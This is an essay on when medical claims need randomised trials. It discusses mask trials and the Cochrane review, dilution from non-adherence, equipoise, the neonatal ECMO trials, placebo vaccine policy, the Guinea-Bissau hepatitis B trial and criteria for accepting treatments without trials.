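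This is the best evidence so far against Xu and Prasad's reply that no trial has shown a benefit in any group of patients, but it is fragile. Green and colleagues chose the group after the trial was over. O'Keeffe and colleagues had already analysed nearly the same group in the same trial, using a cut-off of more than 70% and longer follow-up. They got a ratio of 0.74 with a margin from 0.54 to 1.01, which is compatible with no effect. A result whose statistical significance depends on such small changes justifies another trial, but not yet surgery.

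Powell and Prasad reply to the general argument about missing patients that it leaves us unsure whether the treatment works, that the treatment's supporters still need a positive trial, and that the fault lies in how researchers ran the trial, not in randomisation. All three points apply to renal stenting. In Vascular News' *Renal stenting may benefit patients excluded from randomised trials, says expert consensus*, a supporter of selective stenting concedes that no randomised trial supports treating the patients he thinks likely to benefit. *Renal Angioplasty and Stenting for Atherosclerotic Renal Artery Stenosis* (2025) still blamed the exclusion of high-risk patients 12 years after CORAL. But the missing trial will be hard to run. RADAR, a European attempt, stopped after recruiting 86 of a planned 300 patients, partly because investigators had lost interest after ASTRAL.

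### When people don't use what they were given

A trial can enrol the right people and still miss a benefit if many of those assigned to the treatment don't use it, or if people in the comparison group do. ASTRAL had both problems to a mild degree. Doctors successfully placed stents in 317 of the 403 patients assigned to them, and 24 patients in the other group had the procedure later.

Trials of face masks have had much more trouble keeping people to their assigned groups. In *Facemask against viral respiratory infections among Hajj pilgrims*, 24.7% of the pilgrims offered masks wore them daily, but so did 14.3% of those not offered any. In *Cluster randomised controlled trial to examine medical mask use as source control*, MacIntyre, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked sick people in Beijing to wear masks to protect those around them, but 43 of the 122 people in the comparison group wore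 masks too.

Researchers usually compare everyone assigned to the treatment with everyone assigned to the comparison, whatever they actually did. This is called intention-to-treat analysis. It keeps the groups as alike as chance made them, but it dilutes the effect. If a treatment cuts a user's risk by a share e, and the shares of people using it are u₁ in the treatment group and u₀ in the comparison group, the trial will show a rate ratio of about

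(1 − e × u₁) ÷ (1 − e × u₀)

In the Bangladeshi mask trial, 42.3% of people wore masks where staff promoted them and 13.3% did elsewhere, according to Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023). Suppose that a mask cuts its wearer's risk of catching the virus by 30%, and that 10% of people who never wear one catch it.

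| | Share wearing masks | Share infected |
|---|---|---|
| Masks promoted | 42.3% | 10% × (1 − 0.3 × 0.423) = 8.7% |
| Comparison | 13.3% | 10% × (1 − 0.3 × 0.133) = 9.6% |

The rate ratio is 0.91, so a mask that prevents 30% of infections appears to prevent 9%. Even a perfect mask would appear to prevent only a third. If everyone in one group and nobody in the other wore a mask, about 1,350 people per group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the 30% reduction. With the Bangladeshi rates of use, they would need about 17,000. (These sums assume that a mask protects only its wearer, and that people who choose to wear one face the same risk as everyone else.)

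Comparing the people who wore masks with those who didn't doesn't solve this problem, because it loses the benefit of randomisation. Elgersma, Fretheim and colleagues (2023), in *Association between face mask use and risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, made this comparison among 3,209 Norwegians who had joined a trial of wearing glasses. Those who always or almost always wore a mask reported 40% more COVID-19 than those who never or almost never did. The researchers attribute this to confounding, which is much more plausible than masks causing infection. For instance, people may wear masks because they work in crowded places.

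A safer correction is to divide the difference in outcomes between the randomised groups by their difference in use. In the example, 0.87 percentage points divided by 0.29 gives 3 percentage points, the true effect. But the division also makes the margin of error more than three times as wide, so it can't make up for a trial that was too small.

### Does a filter need a trial?

Some engineers think that trials of masks were a mistake from the start. An essay quoted in Leiter Reports' *Masks actually work for reasons we have long understood* points out that nobody demands randomised trials of seat belts, bike helmets or life jackets, and invokes the parachute joke. Engineers can measure directly what a filter stops. Official standards set out how well respirators, the close-fitting masks used in mining and laboratories, must perform, and millions of workers trust their lives to these respirators.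 The essay argues that a trial of seat belts or masks could at best test ways of getting people to wear them properly.

This is a good argument about filters, but preventing infection also depends on how a mask fits and when people wear it. A miner's respirator fits closely, and he wears it whenever he is near the dust. Someone with a surgical mask may wear it on the bus, take it off to eat and catch the virus from a child at home. Measuring the fabric covers only the first step between the mask and an infection, so the argument does not meet Howick's conditions for doing without a trial.

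Respirators filter better than surgical masks, but five trials with 8,407 people did not show that they prevent more flu. Nearly all of the trials were in health workers. In Cochrane's January 2023 review, *Do physical measures such as hand-washing or wearing masks stop or slow*, the rate ratio for laboratory-confirmed flu was 1.10 with respirators compared with surgical masks, with a margin of error from 0.90 to 1.34. The result does not mean that respirators filter badly. Health workers may have caught flu when they were not wearing them, which would dilute any benefit.

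*How did the international public health establishment fail us on covid*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes and discusses a broader complaint by Trisha Greenhalgh, a health researcher at Oxford. In her account, health authorities began with the belief that the virus spreads through droplets and touch. They treated the lack of mask trials as support for that belief, although laboratory research suggested that the virus also spreads in fine particles that hang in the air. When a Danish trial of masks found no significant benefit, some scientists took this as proof that masks don't work. They then suggested, also without evidence, ways in which masks might do harm.

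Greenhalgh is right that a missing trial was no reason to ignore what was known about particles in the air. But opponents of masks also reasoned from mechanisms. As one reader commented under the post, much of the public case against masks was that the particles were too small for a mask to catch. Better measurements of particles could settle that point, but they couldn't show how many infections a government would prevent by advising people to wear masks.

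Prasad's *Update on Cochrane Review of Masks* holds pills and policies to the same standard, which is what the best randomised studies show. The Norwegian survey, in which mask wearers had more COVID-19, is a good reason to want trials, because confounding was strong enough to make masks look harmful. Confounding could also make a useless mask look helpful if careful people both wore masks and stayed at home. The benefits people hoped for from masks were far less than tenfold, so observational studies were unlikely to settle whether masks worked.

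### Trials in Denmark, Bangladesh and Norway

At least four trials since 2020 have tested whether giving the public masks or mask advice reduces respiratory infection. Prasad dismisses one of them, in Guinea-Bissau, as negative and of low utility. The other three measured different things.

| | Denmark, 2020 | Bangladesh, 2020–21 | Norway, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,024 | About 342,000, in some 600 villages | 4,575 |
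| What the mask group got | Advice and 50 free masks | Free masks and reminders in public | An emailed instruction and a voucher for 50 masks |
| Outcome | Coronavirus infection | Symptoms, with infection confirmed by a blood test | Symptoms reported in an online survey |
| Mask group | 1.8% | 0.68% | 9% |
| Comparison group | 2.1% | 0.76% | 12% |
| Effect (margin of error) | Odds ratio 0.82 (0.54–1.23) | Rate ratio 0.91 (0.82–1.00) | 3.2 points fewer (1.3–5.2) |

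The Danish trial was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit from masks. Henning Bundgaard and his colleagues designed it to detect a halving of infections, and about 2,400 people in each group finished it. They would have needed about 16,500 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of a fifth, so Greenhalgh is about right that the trial was too small "by an order of magnitude". Fewer than half of the mask group said they had worn masks as instructed, which made a benefit even harder to detect. Another reader of Gelman's blog correctly replies that the trial could still have detected a very strong effect, which some people had been claiming. The trial is decent evidence that advising people to wear masks did not prevent most infections, but weak evidence about smaller benefits.

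Jason Abaluck and his colleagues avoided the problem of size in Bangladesh by randomising whole villages. This also let their trial detect any protection that wearers gave their neighbours, which a trial of scattered individuals mostly misses. Using the dilution formula, we would expect a ratio of 0.91 if masks cut the wearer's risk by about 30%, but the margin of error runs from no effect to a reduction of about 57%. People in the mask villages also kept further apart, which may explain part of the difference.

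A reanalysis by Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht found that the staff who recruited households knew which villages were getting masks and enrolled about 9% more people there. Confirmed cases were almost equal, with 1,086 in the mask villages and 1,106 in the others, so nearly all of the apparent benefit comes from dividing the cases by a larger number of people. The benefit is real if the extra people were typical villagers, but it could disappear if staff persuaded more healthy households to join in the mask villages.

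The Norwegian trial had a clear result, but its outcome was open to bias. *Personal protective effect of wearing surgical face masks in public spaces* (Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues, 2024) concludes that wearing a mask in public for 14 days reduces self-reported respiratory symptoms. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who had made the effort to wear a mask may have been less inclined to report a runny nose. The researchers also caution that masks may have led wearers to avoid public places or other people to keep their distance (BMJ Group, 2024). The trial found no significant effect on self-reported COVID-19, but the odds ratio of 1.07 had a margin of error from 0.58 to 1.98, so it provides little evidence about that disease.

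The groups also differed in how many people answered the survey. *Face masks reduced the risk of respiratory infection*, from the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, reports that 20.7% of the mask group dropped out, compared with 13.7% of the other group. In *Adam Cifu and Vinay Prasad are Both Wrong*, Recht notes that telling people to wear a mask had a larger effect on whether they answered the survey than on whether they reported symptoms. He says the trial tested the effect of one email on the answers to another, and he would discard the trial.

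The effect of the missing answers depends on how many of those people were ill. If people who dropped out of the comparison group fell ill at the same rate as those who stayed, 12%, then about 24% of the mask group's dropouts would have to have been ill to cancel the benefit completely. That seems unlikely, since it is nearly three times the rate among people in the mask group who replied. But a rate of around 15% would make the difference compatible with chance, and people who were ill or had stopped wearing their masks could plausibly have been less willing to fill in a form. The trial deserves some weight, though much less than its P value of under 0.001 suggests.

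### What the Cochrane review found

The 2023 review covers 78 trials of masks, hand-washing and other physical measures, including the Danish and Bangladeshi trials but not the later Norwegian one. Paul Glasziou, who had proposed the rule of ten, was one of its authors. Nine community trials of masks, with 276,917 people, gave a rate ratio of 0.95 for flu-like or COVID-like illness, with a margin of error from 0.84 to 1.09. For laboratory-confirmed infections, six trials with 13,919 people gave 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42). The reviewers wrote in the abstract that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to either outcome, but in the key messages for the public they wrote that they were uncertain whether masks help.

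Many commentators said the review had shown that masks don't work. In March 2023 Karla Soares-Weiser, the editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, called this "an inaccurate and misleading interpretation". She said the review had examined programmes to promote masks, with inconclusive results, and could not establish whether wearing a mask reduces a person's risk. She apologised for the wording of the public summary and asked the reviewers to change it. In June 2024 Cochrane announced that it no longer wanted changes, having decided that they would not affect the summary's scientific integrity. In his post, Prasad calls the update "devastating for the editor".

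Soares-Weiser was right about the evidence, though she lost the argument over the wording. At the Bangladeshi rates of use, the hypothetical mask that cut its wearer's risk by 30% would have given a ratio of 0.91. That is inside both of the review's margins of error, so the pooled trials can't distinguish such a mask from a useless one. They are more informative about mask programmes. For flu-like illness, the favourable end of the margin is a reduction of 16%, so a programme like those in the trials is unlikely to reduce cases by much more than that. A government deciding whether to pay for one could reasonably find this disappointing, but a nurse about to enter an infected patient's room would learn almost nothing from it about how well a mask would protect them.

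Later work has not ended the dispute. In 2024 Greenhalgh, Raina MacIntyre and their colleagues reviewed laboratory research, observational studies and trials together. They concluded that respirators work better than surgical masks, and that masks reduce the spread of respiratory infections when people wear them correctly and consistently. That condition explains much of the disagreement with the Cochrane reviewers, who pooled trials in which many people wore masks neither correctly nor consistently.

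### Taking a result somewhere else

Many of the trials in the Cochrane review took place when fewer viruses were circulating than during the COVID-19 pandemic, which affects how many infections a measure can prevent. In nine trials of hand-washing programmes, acute respiratory infections fell by 14%, from 380 to 327 per 1,000 people. In a quiet season with 38 infections per 1,000, the same percentage reduction would prevent about five infections per 1,000 instead of 53, and the programme might not be worth its cost.

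The size of a treatment's effect can also differ outside the trial. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 2018 that even a sound trial result applies first to the people who were in the trial. To use it elsewhere, we need to know why the treatment worked and whether the conditions that helped it are present there. When the Norwegian Institute of Public Health translated its result into 3,300 fewer infections per 100,000 inhabitants of Norway, it assumed that the whole population would respond as the volunteers did and treated reported symptoms as infections.

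In Bangladesh, staff handed out masks and reminded people in person for weeks, and most villagers still didn't wear them properly. A government that only announces a recommendation might raise mask use by much less than the trial's 29 points, and the dilution formula would then predict a smaller effect from the same masks. In a city where most people already wear masks, promoting them may have little further effect.

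Knowledge of mechanisms can help us judge whether a trial's result applies outside the trial. We know from physics that the result of the parachute trial doesn't apply to a jump from 4,000 metres. Nobody understands kidney arteries that well, so specialists still disagree about whether CORAL's results apply to the patients whom doctors kept out of it.

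## When is it wrong to wait for a trial or to run one?

The doctors who kept patients out of CORAL did not want chance to decide whether a very sick person got a stent. The same worry can apply to a whole country, because most of the people who might benefit from a treatment go without it while researchers run a trial.

### What waiting costs

In *Parachute approach to evidence based medicine* (2006), Potts, Prata and colleagues used Smith and Pell's joke to make a moral argument. They argued that in poor countries, a simple treatment for a common cause of death can save so many people that governments should act on good science before the trials are done. Their examples were a drink for children with diarrhoea, circumcision to protect men from HIV, and a cheap pill that limits bleeding after childbirth. They accepted that trials are essential in many other settings, particularly where few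 people still die and a new treatment offers only a small improvement.

The drink is the most convincing example. Diarrhoea killed an estimated 4.6 million children in 1980, largely by draining them of fluid. A drip replaces the fluid but needs a clinic, whereas a parent can give a child water mixed with sugar and salts at home. The World Health Organization (WHO) began promoting the drink in 1981, and Potts and colleagues report that later trials found it as effective as a drip. A Cochrane review found it slightly less effective, with one extra treatment failure for every 25 children given the drink, but most of the dying children could not reach a drip. Doctors also had striking evidence that the drink was better than nothing. In a camp for refugees from the 1971 war in Bangladesh, the Indian doctor Dilip Mahalanabis used it when drips ran short, and about 3.6% of patients died instead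 of about 30%.

Circumcision was a harder case. Observational studies had linked it to roughly half the risk of HIV infection, and Potts and colleagues thought that governments should ideally have offered it on a large scale from the 1990s. Participants at a 2002 conference preferred to wait for trials. The first trial began near Johannesburg in 2003 with more than 3,000 men. The rate ratio for infection was 0.40 (margin of error 0.24 to 0.68), and the investigators stopped the trial early. Two more trials, in Kenya and Uganda, were stopped in December 2006 after results showed reductions of about half, and WHO recommended circumcision the following March.

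The observational studies were therefore right, but the effect they found was about as large as the one that earlier studies had wrongly credited to hormone replacement therapy. Confounding was possible in both cases. Circumcised men, for example, often belonged to different religious communities and led different lives. Nobody could have told from the size of the effects which one a trial would confirm. Potts and colleagues also expected circumcision to benefit women. When researchers in Uganda circumcised men who already had HIV, 18% of their female partners caught it, compared with 12% in the comparison group. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial found no sign that circumcision protected these women.

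The alternative to the pill, misoprostol, is oxytocin, which a skilled person must inject and which keeps less well in the heat. Potts and colleagues rightly argued that a woman giving birth at home in a village cannot get oxytocin, so it hardly matters which drug is better. A week after their article appeared, the Lancet published a trial of 1,620 women in rural India, in which 6.4% of those given misoprostol bled heavily, against 12.0% of those given a placebo. Birth attendants would have to treat 18 women to prevent one haemorrhage. Even after this convincing trial, WHO took until 2011 to list misoprostol as an essential medicine for this purpose.

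All three treatments worked, but Potts and colleagues had chosen them. Another simple treatment for dying children fitted their description but failed. Doctors in rich countries gave large amounts of fluid quickly, through a drip, to children in shock from a severe infection. The FEAST trial tested this on 3,141 children in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Within 48 hours, about 10.5% of those given rapid fluids had died, compared with 7.3% of the others, which is about one extra death for every 30 children treated.

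Potts and colleagues asked officials to weigh local risks and benefits, and the result depends partly on whether anyone would discover a mistake. Suppose a treatment has an 80% chance of preventing 1,000 deaths a year and a 20% chance of causing 1,000. Acting at once saves 600 lives a year on average, or 1,200 during the two years a trial would take. If officials act without a trial and nobody ever discovers the mistake, the average saving over 20 years is 12,000 lives. If they wait two years and then adopt the treatment only if it works, the average saving is 0.8 × 1,000 × 18, or 14,400. It may be best to start treating people and run the trial at the same time. The Johannesburg investigators offered the comparison group circumcision after 21 months, and where surgeons can't reach everyone straight away, choosing the first patients by lottery doesn't reduce the number treated.

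### "Which half?"

The American surgeon E. E. Peacock told a story about an eminent surgeon from Boston who lectured at Peacock's medical school and described many successful operations to repair blood vessels. A student asked whether he had any controls. The surgeon hit the desk and asked if the student meant that he should have left half of his patients without an operation. The student said yes. "That would have doomed half of them to their death," the surgeon said, and the student asked, "Which half?" NCPA's *Perils of Clinical Trials* traces the story to a 1972 issue of Medical World News.

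In the 1950s doctors gave premature babies the antibiotic chloramphenicol to prevent infections. When researchers finally tested this in a trial, about 60% of the babies given the drug died, against about 19% of those given no antibiotic. Neonatology on the Web notes that the trial was attacked in the US Senate for assigning babies at random. It also points out that a doctor may give an untested treatment to every patient because it is fashionable, but faces criticism for testing it on half of them.

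Marginal Revolution's *The Ethics of Random Clinical Trials* (2010) retold Peacock's story when a New York politician accused the city of making guinea pigs of vulnerable people. The city was testing a homelessness prevention programme by denying it to half of a group of at-risk families. This time the families denied help did worse, with about 14.5% later spending time in a shelter, compared with 8% of those who got it.

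### Whose uncertainty counts?

The student's question is a good one only while the answer is unknown, which is the idea behind equipoise. *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) describes a version associated with the legal scholar Charles Fried, in which a doctor may offer a patient a place in a trial only if the doctor herself does not know which treatment is better.

That rule would prevent nearly every trial, even though it sounds decent. *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) calls an exact balance of all the evidence, including hunches, "theoretical equipoise". Researchers have usually lost this balance before a trial starts, because they propose the trial when a new treatment looks promising. If they haven't, the first results will upset it. Suppose a doctor initially thinks every possible success rate is equally likely for treatments A and B. The first patient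 on B recovers and the first on A does not. By the rules of probability, she should now be 83% sure that B is better.

Freedman rejected several ways around the problem. Investigators could let a committee keep the early results from them, but he compared this to a doctor who doesn't phone the laboratory for a patient's test results. Patients could volunteer to risk the worse treatment for the sake of science, but he doubted that enough would, especially among the very ill.

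Freedman proposed instead that the uncertainty of the expert community should count. "Clinical equipoise" exists when expert doctors honestly disagree about which treatment is better, or soon will. A doctor who strongly prefers one treatment may then enrol patients, provided she recognises that competent colleagues prefer the other. Freedman also required a trial design that could reasonably be expected to settle the disagreement if the trial succeeded.

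Freedman's reason was that medicine is a shared practice, and the profession licenses doctors for knowledge that others have checked rather than for a talent for guessing. One objection is that the patient has come to this particular doctor, who is offering an even chance of a treatment the doctor believes is worse. Freedman's argument is convincing when the doctor's belief is a hunch, since the forecasting studies give her little reason to trust it. It is weaker when she has good evidence that her colleagues have ignored.

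Equipoise also depends on the outcome being studied. Surgeons used the drug aprotinin to reduce bleeding. Researchers who pooled 64 trials of it found that the estimated effect had stabilised after the first 12. The other 52 exposed patients to inferior care to answer a question that the first 12 had already answered. But most of those trials were too small to measure the drug's effect on deaths. A trial of 2,331 heart surgery patients, published in 2008, found that 6% died on aprotinin and about 4% on two older drugs.

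### The newborns and the heart-lung machine

In some newborn babies, the blood vessels in the lungs stay tightly closed, as they were in the womb, and the blood picks up too little oxygen. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), the heart-lung support that Pereira and colleagues singled out for its large effect on survival, does the work of the lungs for a few days. The machine pumps the baby's blood past a membrane, where it takes up oxygen, then warms the blood and returns it to the body. The treatment is dangerous because surgeons may have to tie off an artery in the neck, and the drugs that stop blood from clotting in the machine can cause bleeding in the brain.

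Robert Bartlett, an American surgeon, first saved a newborn with extracorporeal circulation in 1975. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985), Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues report that 28 of the first 40 larger babies treated survived, though doctors had judged all 40 to be dying. They believed at least 80% of such babies would die on ordinary care, meaning a ventilator and drugs. They felt they needed a randomised trial but were "reluctant to withhold a lifesaving treatment from alternate patients", so they chose a design called "play the winner".

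The design works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for ordinary care, and each baby gets the treatment on the ball drawn, which then goes back. The researchers add a ball for that treatment if the baby lives, or for the other treatment if the baby dies. The first baby drew ECMO and lived. The second drew ordinary care and died, which made the odds for the next baby three to one in favour of ECMO. Eight more babies drew ECMO and lived, and the team then gave it to two others, who also lived.

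The design made a lopsided result like this likely. If ECMO always succeeds and ordinary care always fails, every baby adds an ECMO ball, whichever treatment it gets. The kth baby then has a 1/(k + 1) chance of ordinary care. Out of ten babies, about two would get ordinary care on average, and there is a 36% chance that at most one would. Bartlett and colleagues admitted that they should have started with two or three balls of each kind.

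They wrote that the study proved ECMO improved survival. Many doctors were unconvinced, since one death is almost no evidence about a death rate. Ware (1989) adds in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* that the baby who died was the most severely ill in the study, and that another hospital had just reported that all 15 of its babies survived on a modified form of ventilation.

James Ware, a Harvard statistician, helped design the next trial, in Boston. His team searched two hospitals' records from 1982 and 1983 and found that 11 of 13 babies with the severe condition had died. The trial began in 1986. Each baby had an equal chance of receiving ECMO or ordinary care, and randomisation would end at the fourth death in either group. By the time it ended, 19 babies had been randomised, and four of the ten on ordinary care had died, compared with none of the nine on ECMO. The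 next 20 babies all received ECMO, and one died.

The British trial was much larger. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) reports that 55 hospitals enrolled 185 babies with severe breathing failure from various causes. Half were assigned to go to one of five ECMO centres, and the rest stayed where they were. The steering committee stopped recruitment early, in November 1995, because ECMO had a clear advantage.

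| | Deaths with ECMO | Deaths with ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Boston, randomised babies | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Boston, later babies | 1 of 20 | no babies |
| Britain, 1996 | 30 of 93 (32%) | 54 of 92 (59%) |

In the British trial, the rate ratio was 0.55 (margin of error 0.39 to 0.77), and one more baby survived for about every four that doctors sent for ECMO. In each group, one of the children followed to the age of one was severely disabled.

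### Were the later trials wrong?

About 24 more of the 92 British babies on ordinary care would have survived if their death rate had matched that of the others. Critics think doctors already knew enough to prevent such deaths. In *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation and the Ethics of Clinical Research in Pediatrics*, Lantos and Frader call it unrealistic to insist that only randomised trials can establish a new treatment's risks and benefits.

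Worrall (2008), in *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine*, argues that whether a trial is ethical depends on what counts as evidence. He rejects the view that only randomised trials count. On that view, everyone is in equipoise, with no grounds to prefer either treatment, until the first randomised trial, so running that trial can never be unethical, however many patients the treatment has already saved. He also objects to ignoring the 20 later babies in Boston, 19 of whom lived, merely because their treatment was not randomly assigned.

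The statistician Stuart Pocock, however, argued in 1993 that 19 randomised babies were too few to justify using ECMO everywhere. If the treatments were equally good, all four deaths would fall in the ordinary-care group 5.4% of the time, and in either one of the two groups 8.7% of the time (the two-sided test). Two of the British investigators, Macrae and Field, recall in *Our study 20 years on* (2016) that the poor quality of the American trials and doubts about cost-effectiveness had held back the wider use of ECMO.

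The essay *The Parachute Problem* points out that the dispute over ECMO was about how many babies would have died without it, since hardly anyone doubted that babies on ECMO usually lived. Bartlett estimated that at least 80% would have died without it, and the Boston records gave 85%, but only 40% of the babies on ordinary care in the Boston trial died. Ordinary care had been improving. At Yale, five of six babies who met Bartlett's criteria died in 1980 and 1981, but only one of ten in 1986 to 1988.

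The essay concludes that randomised trials were a poor way to settle this and were therefore not ethically defensible, but the death rates it reports suggest the opposite. Among babies whom doctors considered desperately ill, 10% died at Yale, 40% in Boston and 59% in Britain, so comparing hospitals or decades could have made ECMO look either highly effective or needlessly dangerous. The Boston trial is easy to defend on these grounds. The British trial is harder to defend because its investigators knew the Boston results. But Britain had opened its first ECMO centre only in 1989, and many of the babies on ordinary care would probably have had no other treatment available.

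The first of the three trials may be the least defensible, although its designers meant it to be the kindest. It met Freedman's condition that experts disagree, but it was likely to put only one or two babies on ordinary care, so it was unlikely to settle the disagreement. One baby went without ECMO, and sceptics still needed another trial.

### Placebos and new vaccines

*Duty and healing*, an account of Freedman's work, explains that equipoise does not allow researchers to give a placebo in place of a proven treatment. This principle is now at issue in American vaccine policy. In spring 2025 the US health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that all new vaccines would need placebo-controlled safety trials before approval. It argued that most childhood vaccines had never had such a trial. Critics replied that several had, and that companies already test vaccines against placebo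 when no vaccine for the disease exists. When there is an existing vaccine, companies compare the new one with it, because a placebo would leave children unprotected.

The department is right that this method will not reveal a harm that both vaccines cause equally. But an ordinary placebo trial would usually miss a rare harm too. If a vaccine injures one child in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 vaccinated children has a 74% chance of including no cases. Much larger trials are possible when there is equipoise. In 1999, a rotavirus vaccine left the American market because it had caused bowel obstructions in roughly one in 10,000 babies. Two companies later each tested a replacement against placebo in more than 60,000 babies.

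The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied the stricter approach to COVID-19 boosters. In May 2025 its commissioner, Martin Makary, and its new head of vaccines, Vinay Prasad, said they would want placebo-controlled trials before approving boosters for healthy people under 65. Most of these people already had some immunity, so the benefit of another dose was at least uncertain. In December 2025 twelve former FDA commissioners warned that broader plans of this kind would slow vaccine updates.

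The agency has also used the opposite principle, that a comparison group should get the best proven option. In February 2026 it refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine because older people in the comparison group had received a standard flu vaccine instead of the stronger one recommended at their age. It changed its mind about a week later. The critics use the same principle to argue against placebos.

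### Hepatitis B vaccine in Guinea-Bissau

In December 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) awarded $1.6 million for a trial in Guinea-Bissau, where nearly a fifth of the population has hepatitis B. WHO recommends vaccinating babies at birth, but Guinea-Bissau starts at six weeks. The Bandim Health Project, a Danish research group, planned to randomise 14,000 newborns. Half of them would have received the vaccine at six weeks, as MyJoyOnline and other outlets report, although allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Cancels Controversial US-Funded Hepatitis B Vaccine Trial on Newborns* (2026) describes them as "being denied the shot".

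The researchers wanted to know whether a dose of hepatitis B vaccine at birth affects children's health in ways other than preventing hepatitis B, including their overall risk of death, because some earlier studies had raised that possibility. The government planned to introduce the birth dose in 2028, which the researchers called a "window of opportunity", according to NOTUS's *Guinea-Bissau Suspends U.S.-Backed Hepatitis B Vaccine Trial Pending Review*. They could argue that all 14,000 babies would wait until six weeks without the trial, and only 7,000 with it.

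WHO said in February 2026 that the delay would expose newborns to "serious and potentially irreversible harm" (quoted in CIDRAP's *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial*). If a fifth of mothers are infected, about 1,400 of the 7,000 babies in the delayed group would be born to infected mothers. If a tenth of those babies caught the virus because of the wait, about 140 would be infected, most of them for life. Between 15% and 25% of people infected that young die early from liver disease, so a rough estimate is that 20 to 35 of these children might eventually die this way. Critics at the University of Washington point out that the trial would not have recorded these deaths, because cirrhosis and liver cancer take decades to develop and the researchers planned to follow the children for five years.

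Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026) revises the design by adding a placebo and testing mothers for hepatitis B and HIV. The tests would identify the babies in most danger, but not those who might catch hepatitis B from somebody else. Guinea-Bissau's ethics committee approved the new version in July, and the University of Southern Denmark in October.

Guinea-Bissau's health minister called the hepatitis vaccine trial "suspended or cancelled" in January (Cullinan's *‘Suspended or Cancelled’* (2026)), and in October he said it was still suspended. Police seized vaccines from the research centre that month. In November one of the researchers confirmed that the trial had failed to get government approval and called this a "significant setback" for African science (Dominican Republic Post's *Why Guinea-Bissau halted a controversial hepatitis vaccine trial for babies* (2026)).

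The argument that the babies would have waited anyway helps to excuse the British ECMO trial, but it is weaker here. Britain could not quickly build enough ECMO centres, while a birth dose needs only a vaccine that Guinea-Bissau already uses. Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026) reports that officials may now introduce the dose in early 2027. The question about overall deaths would also have been hard to settle with this trial, because other Danish scientists have accused the group's leaders of playing down results that don't fit their theories.

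### Treatments for one patient

Nobody can randomise patients when there is only one. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, born with a single-gene fault that lets ammonia build up in the blood. About one baby in 1.3 million has this disease, and roughly half of those with the severe form die in infancy. The doctors made a gene-editing drug for his mutation within about six months. After treatment he could eat more protein and needed less medicine.

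In November 2025 Prasad and Makary described an approval route for such drugs, the "plausible mechanism" pathway, in the New England Journal of Medicine, and the FDA published draft guidance in February 2026. A developer has to identify the specific biological fault, aim the drug at it, know how the disease progresses without treatment, confirm that the drug reached its target and show that patients improve. After the developer successfully treats several patients in a row, the FDA could license the method, and the company would have to keep collecting data on safety and benefit.

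Prasad usually insists on trials, so his support shows how strong the case is for these diseases. The conditions resemble Howick's test for mechanistic reasoning, because a known fault in one gene gives a short chain of causes. The conditions also require evidence that patients improve, which the makers of encainide and flecainide did not have to provide.

Critics worry about mechanisms that could offset the benefit, such as edits in the wrong place that might cause cancer years later. Seeing no serious harm in five patients in a row is still compatible with a true rate of harm as high as 52%. Comparing new patients with past ones can also mislead, as it did with ECMO. KJ's survival is weak evidence by itself, since about half of babies with his disease survive infancy anyway. The change in his diet and medicine is more informative. The pathway is easiest to justify for a rapidly fatal disease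 caused by one gene. It would be much riskier if companies used it for milder or more common conditions, where they could run a trial.

### Using, paying and permitting

Doctors, regulators and health services can reasonably require different proof of the same treatment. A doctor with a dying patient has to choose now from the treatments available. She may use a promising one if the alternative is nearly certain death, even though the evidence for it would not meet a journal's standards. KJ's doctors were in this position.

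A regulator decides for patients it will never see, including some who are less ill than the first patients treated. It needs good evidence that the benefit is real and the harms are acceptable, but it can leave the final choice to doctors and families. Recommending something to healthy people requires stronger evidence, because most of them would have been fine without it. A trial was therefore more valuable for circumcision, which WHO was to recommend to millions of healthy men, than for a drink that parents give to a child who is already dehydrated.

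A health service that pays for a treatment needs to know the size of the benefit, since the money could help somebody else. If ECMO costs an extra £20,000 per baby and four babies must have it for one more to survive, each extra survivor costs £80,000. If ordinary care improved so much that 40 babies had to have ECMO for one more to survive, it would still work, but each extra survivor would cost £800,000. Frank Shann, an intensive care specialist, suggested that the babies in the British trial did better because the ECMO centres gave better overall care. The trial's investigators dispute this in *UK trial of policy of neonatal ECMO provides most reliable information* (Elbourne, Grant and colleagues, 1999). A health service deciding whether to buy more machines would need to know who was right, even though a doctor deciding whether to send a baby to one of those centres would not.

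## How can we tell which claims need a trial?

Doctors, regulators and health services may want different amounts of proof, but they can all ask the same questions about a treatment before deciding to wait for a trial. Some of these questions come from several writers in the parachute debate, and together the questions make a workable test.

### Six criteria in one test

Three of the criteria for accepting a treatment without a trial come from Glasziou and his colleagues. The condition should follow a predictable course without treatment, and the treatment's effect should be fast and too large for any plausible bias to explain, which they put at a rate ratio above ten. The other criteria are Howick's conditions for trusting a mechanism. The chain of causes should be short, with every step verified, and end in an outcome that matters in itself, and there should be no plausible harm that could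 offset the benefit.

The table applies these criteria to five claims. The stroke drug is the one described earlier, which lowers the five-year risk from 10% to 8%. The school programme produces a gain of 0.06 of a standard deviation, the average in the large education trials.

| | Parachute | Insulin for type 1 diabetes | Flossing | Stroke drug | School programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable without it? | Yes, death | Yes, death | Partly | No, 90% escape a stroke anyway | No, pupils learn anyway |
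| Fast effect? | Seconds | Hours | Months for gums, decades for teeth | Years | Months |
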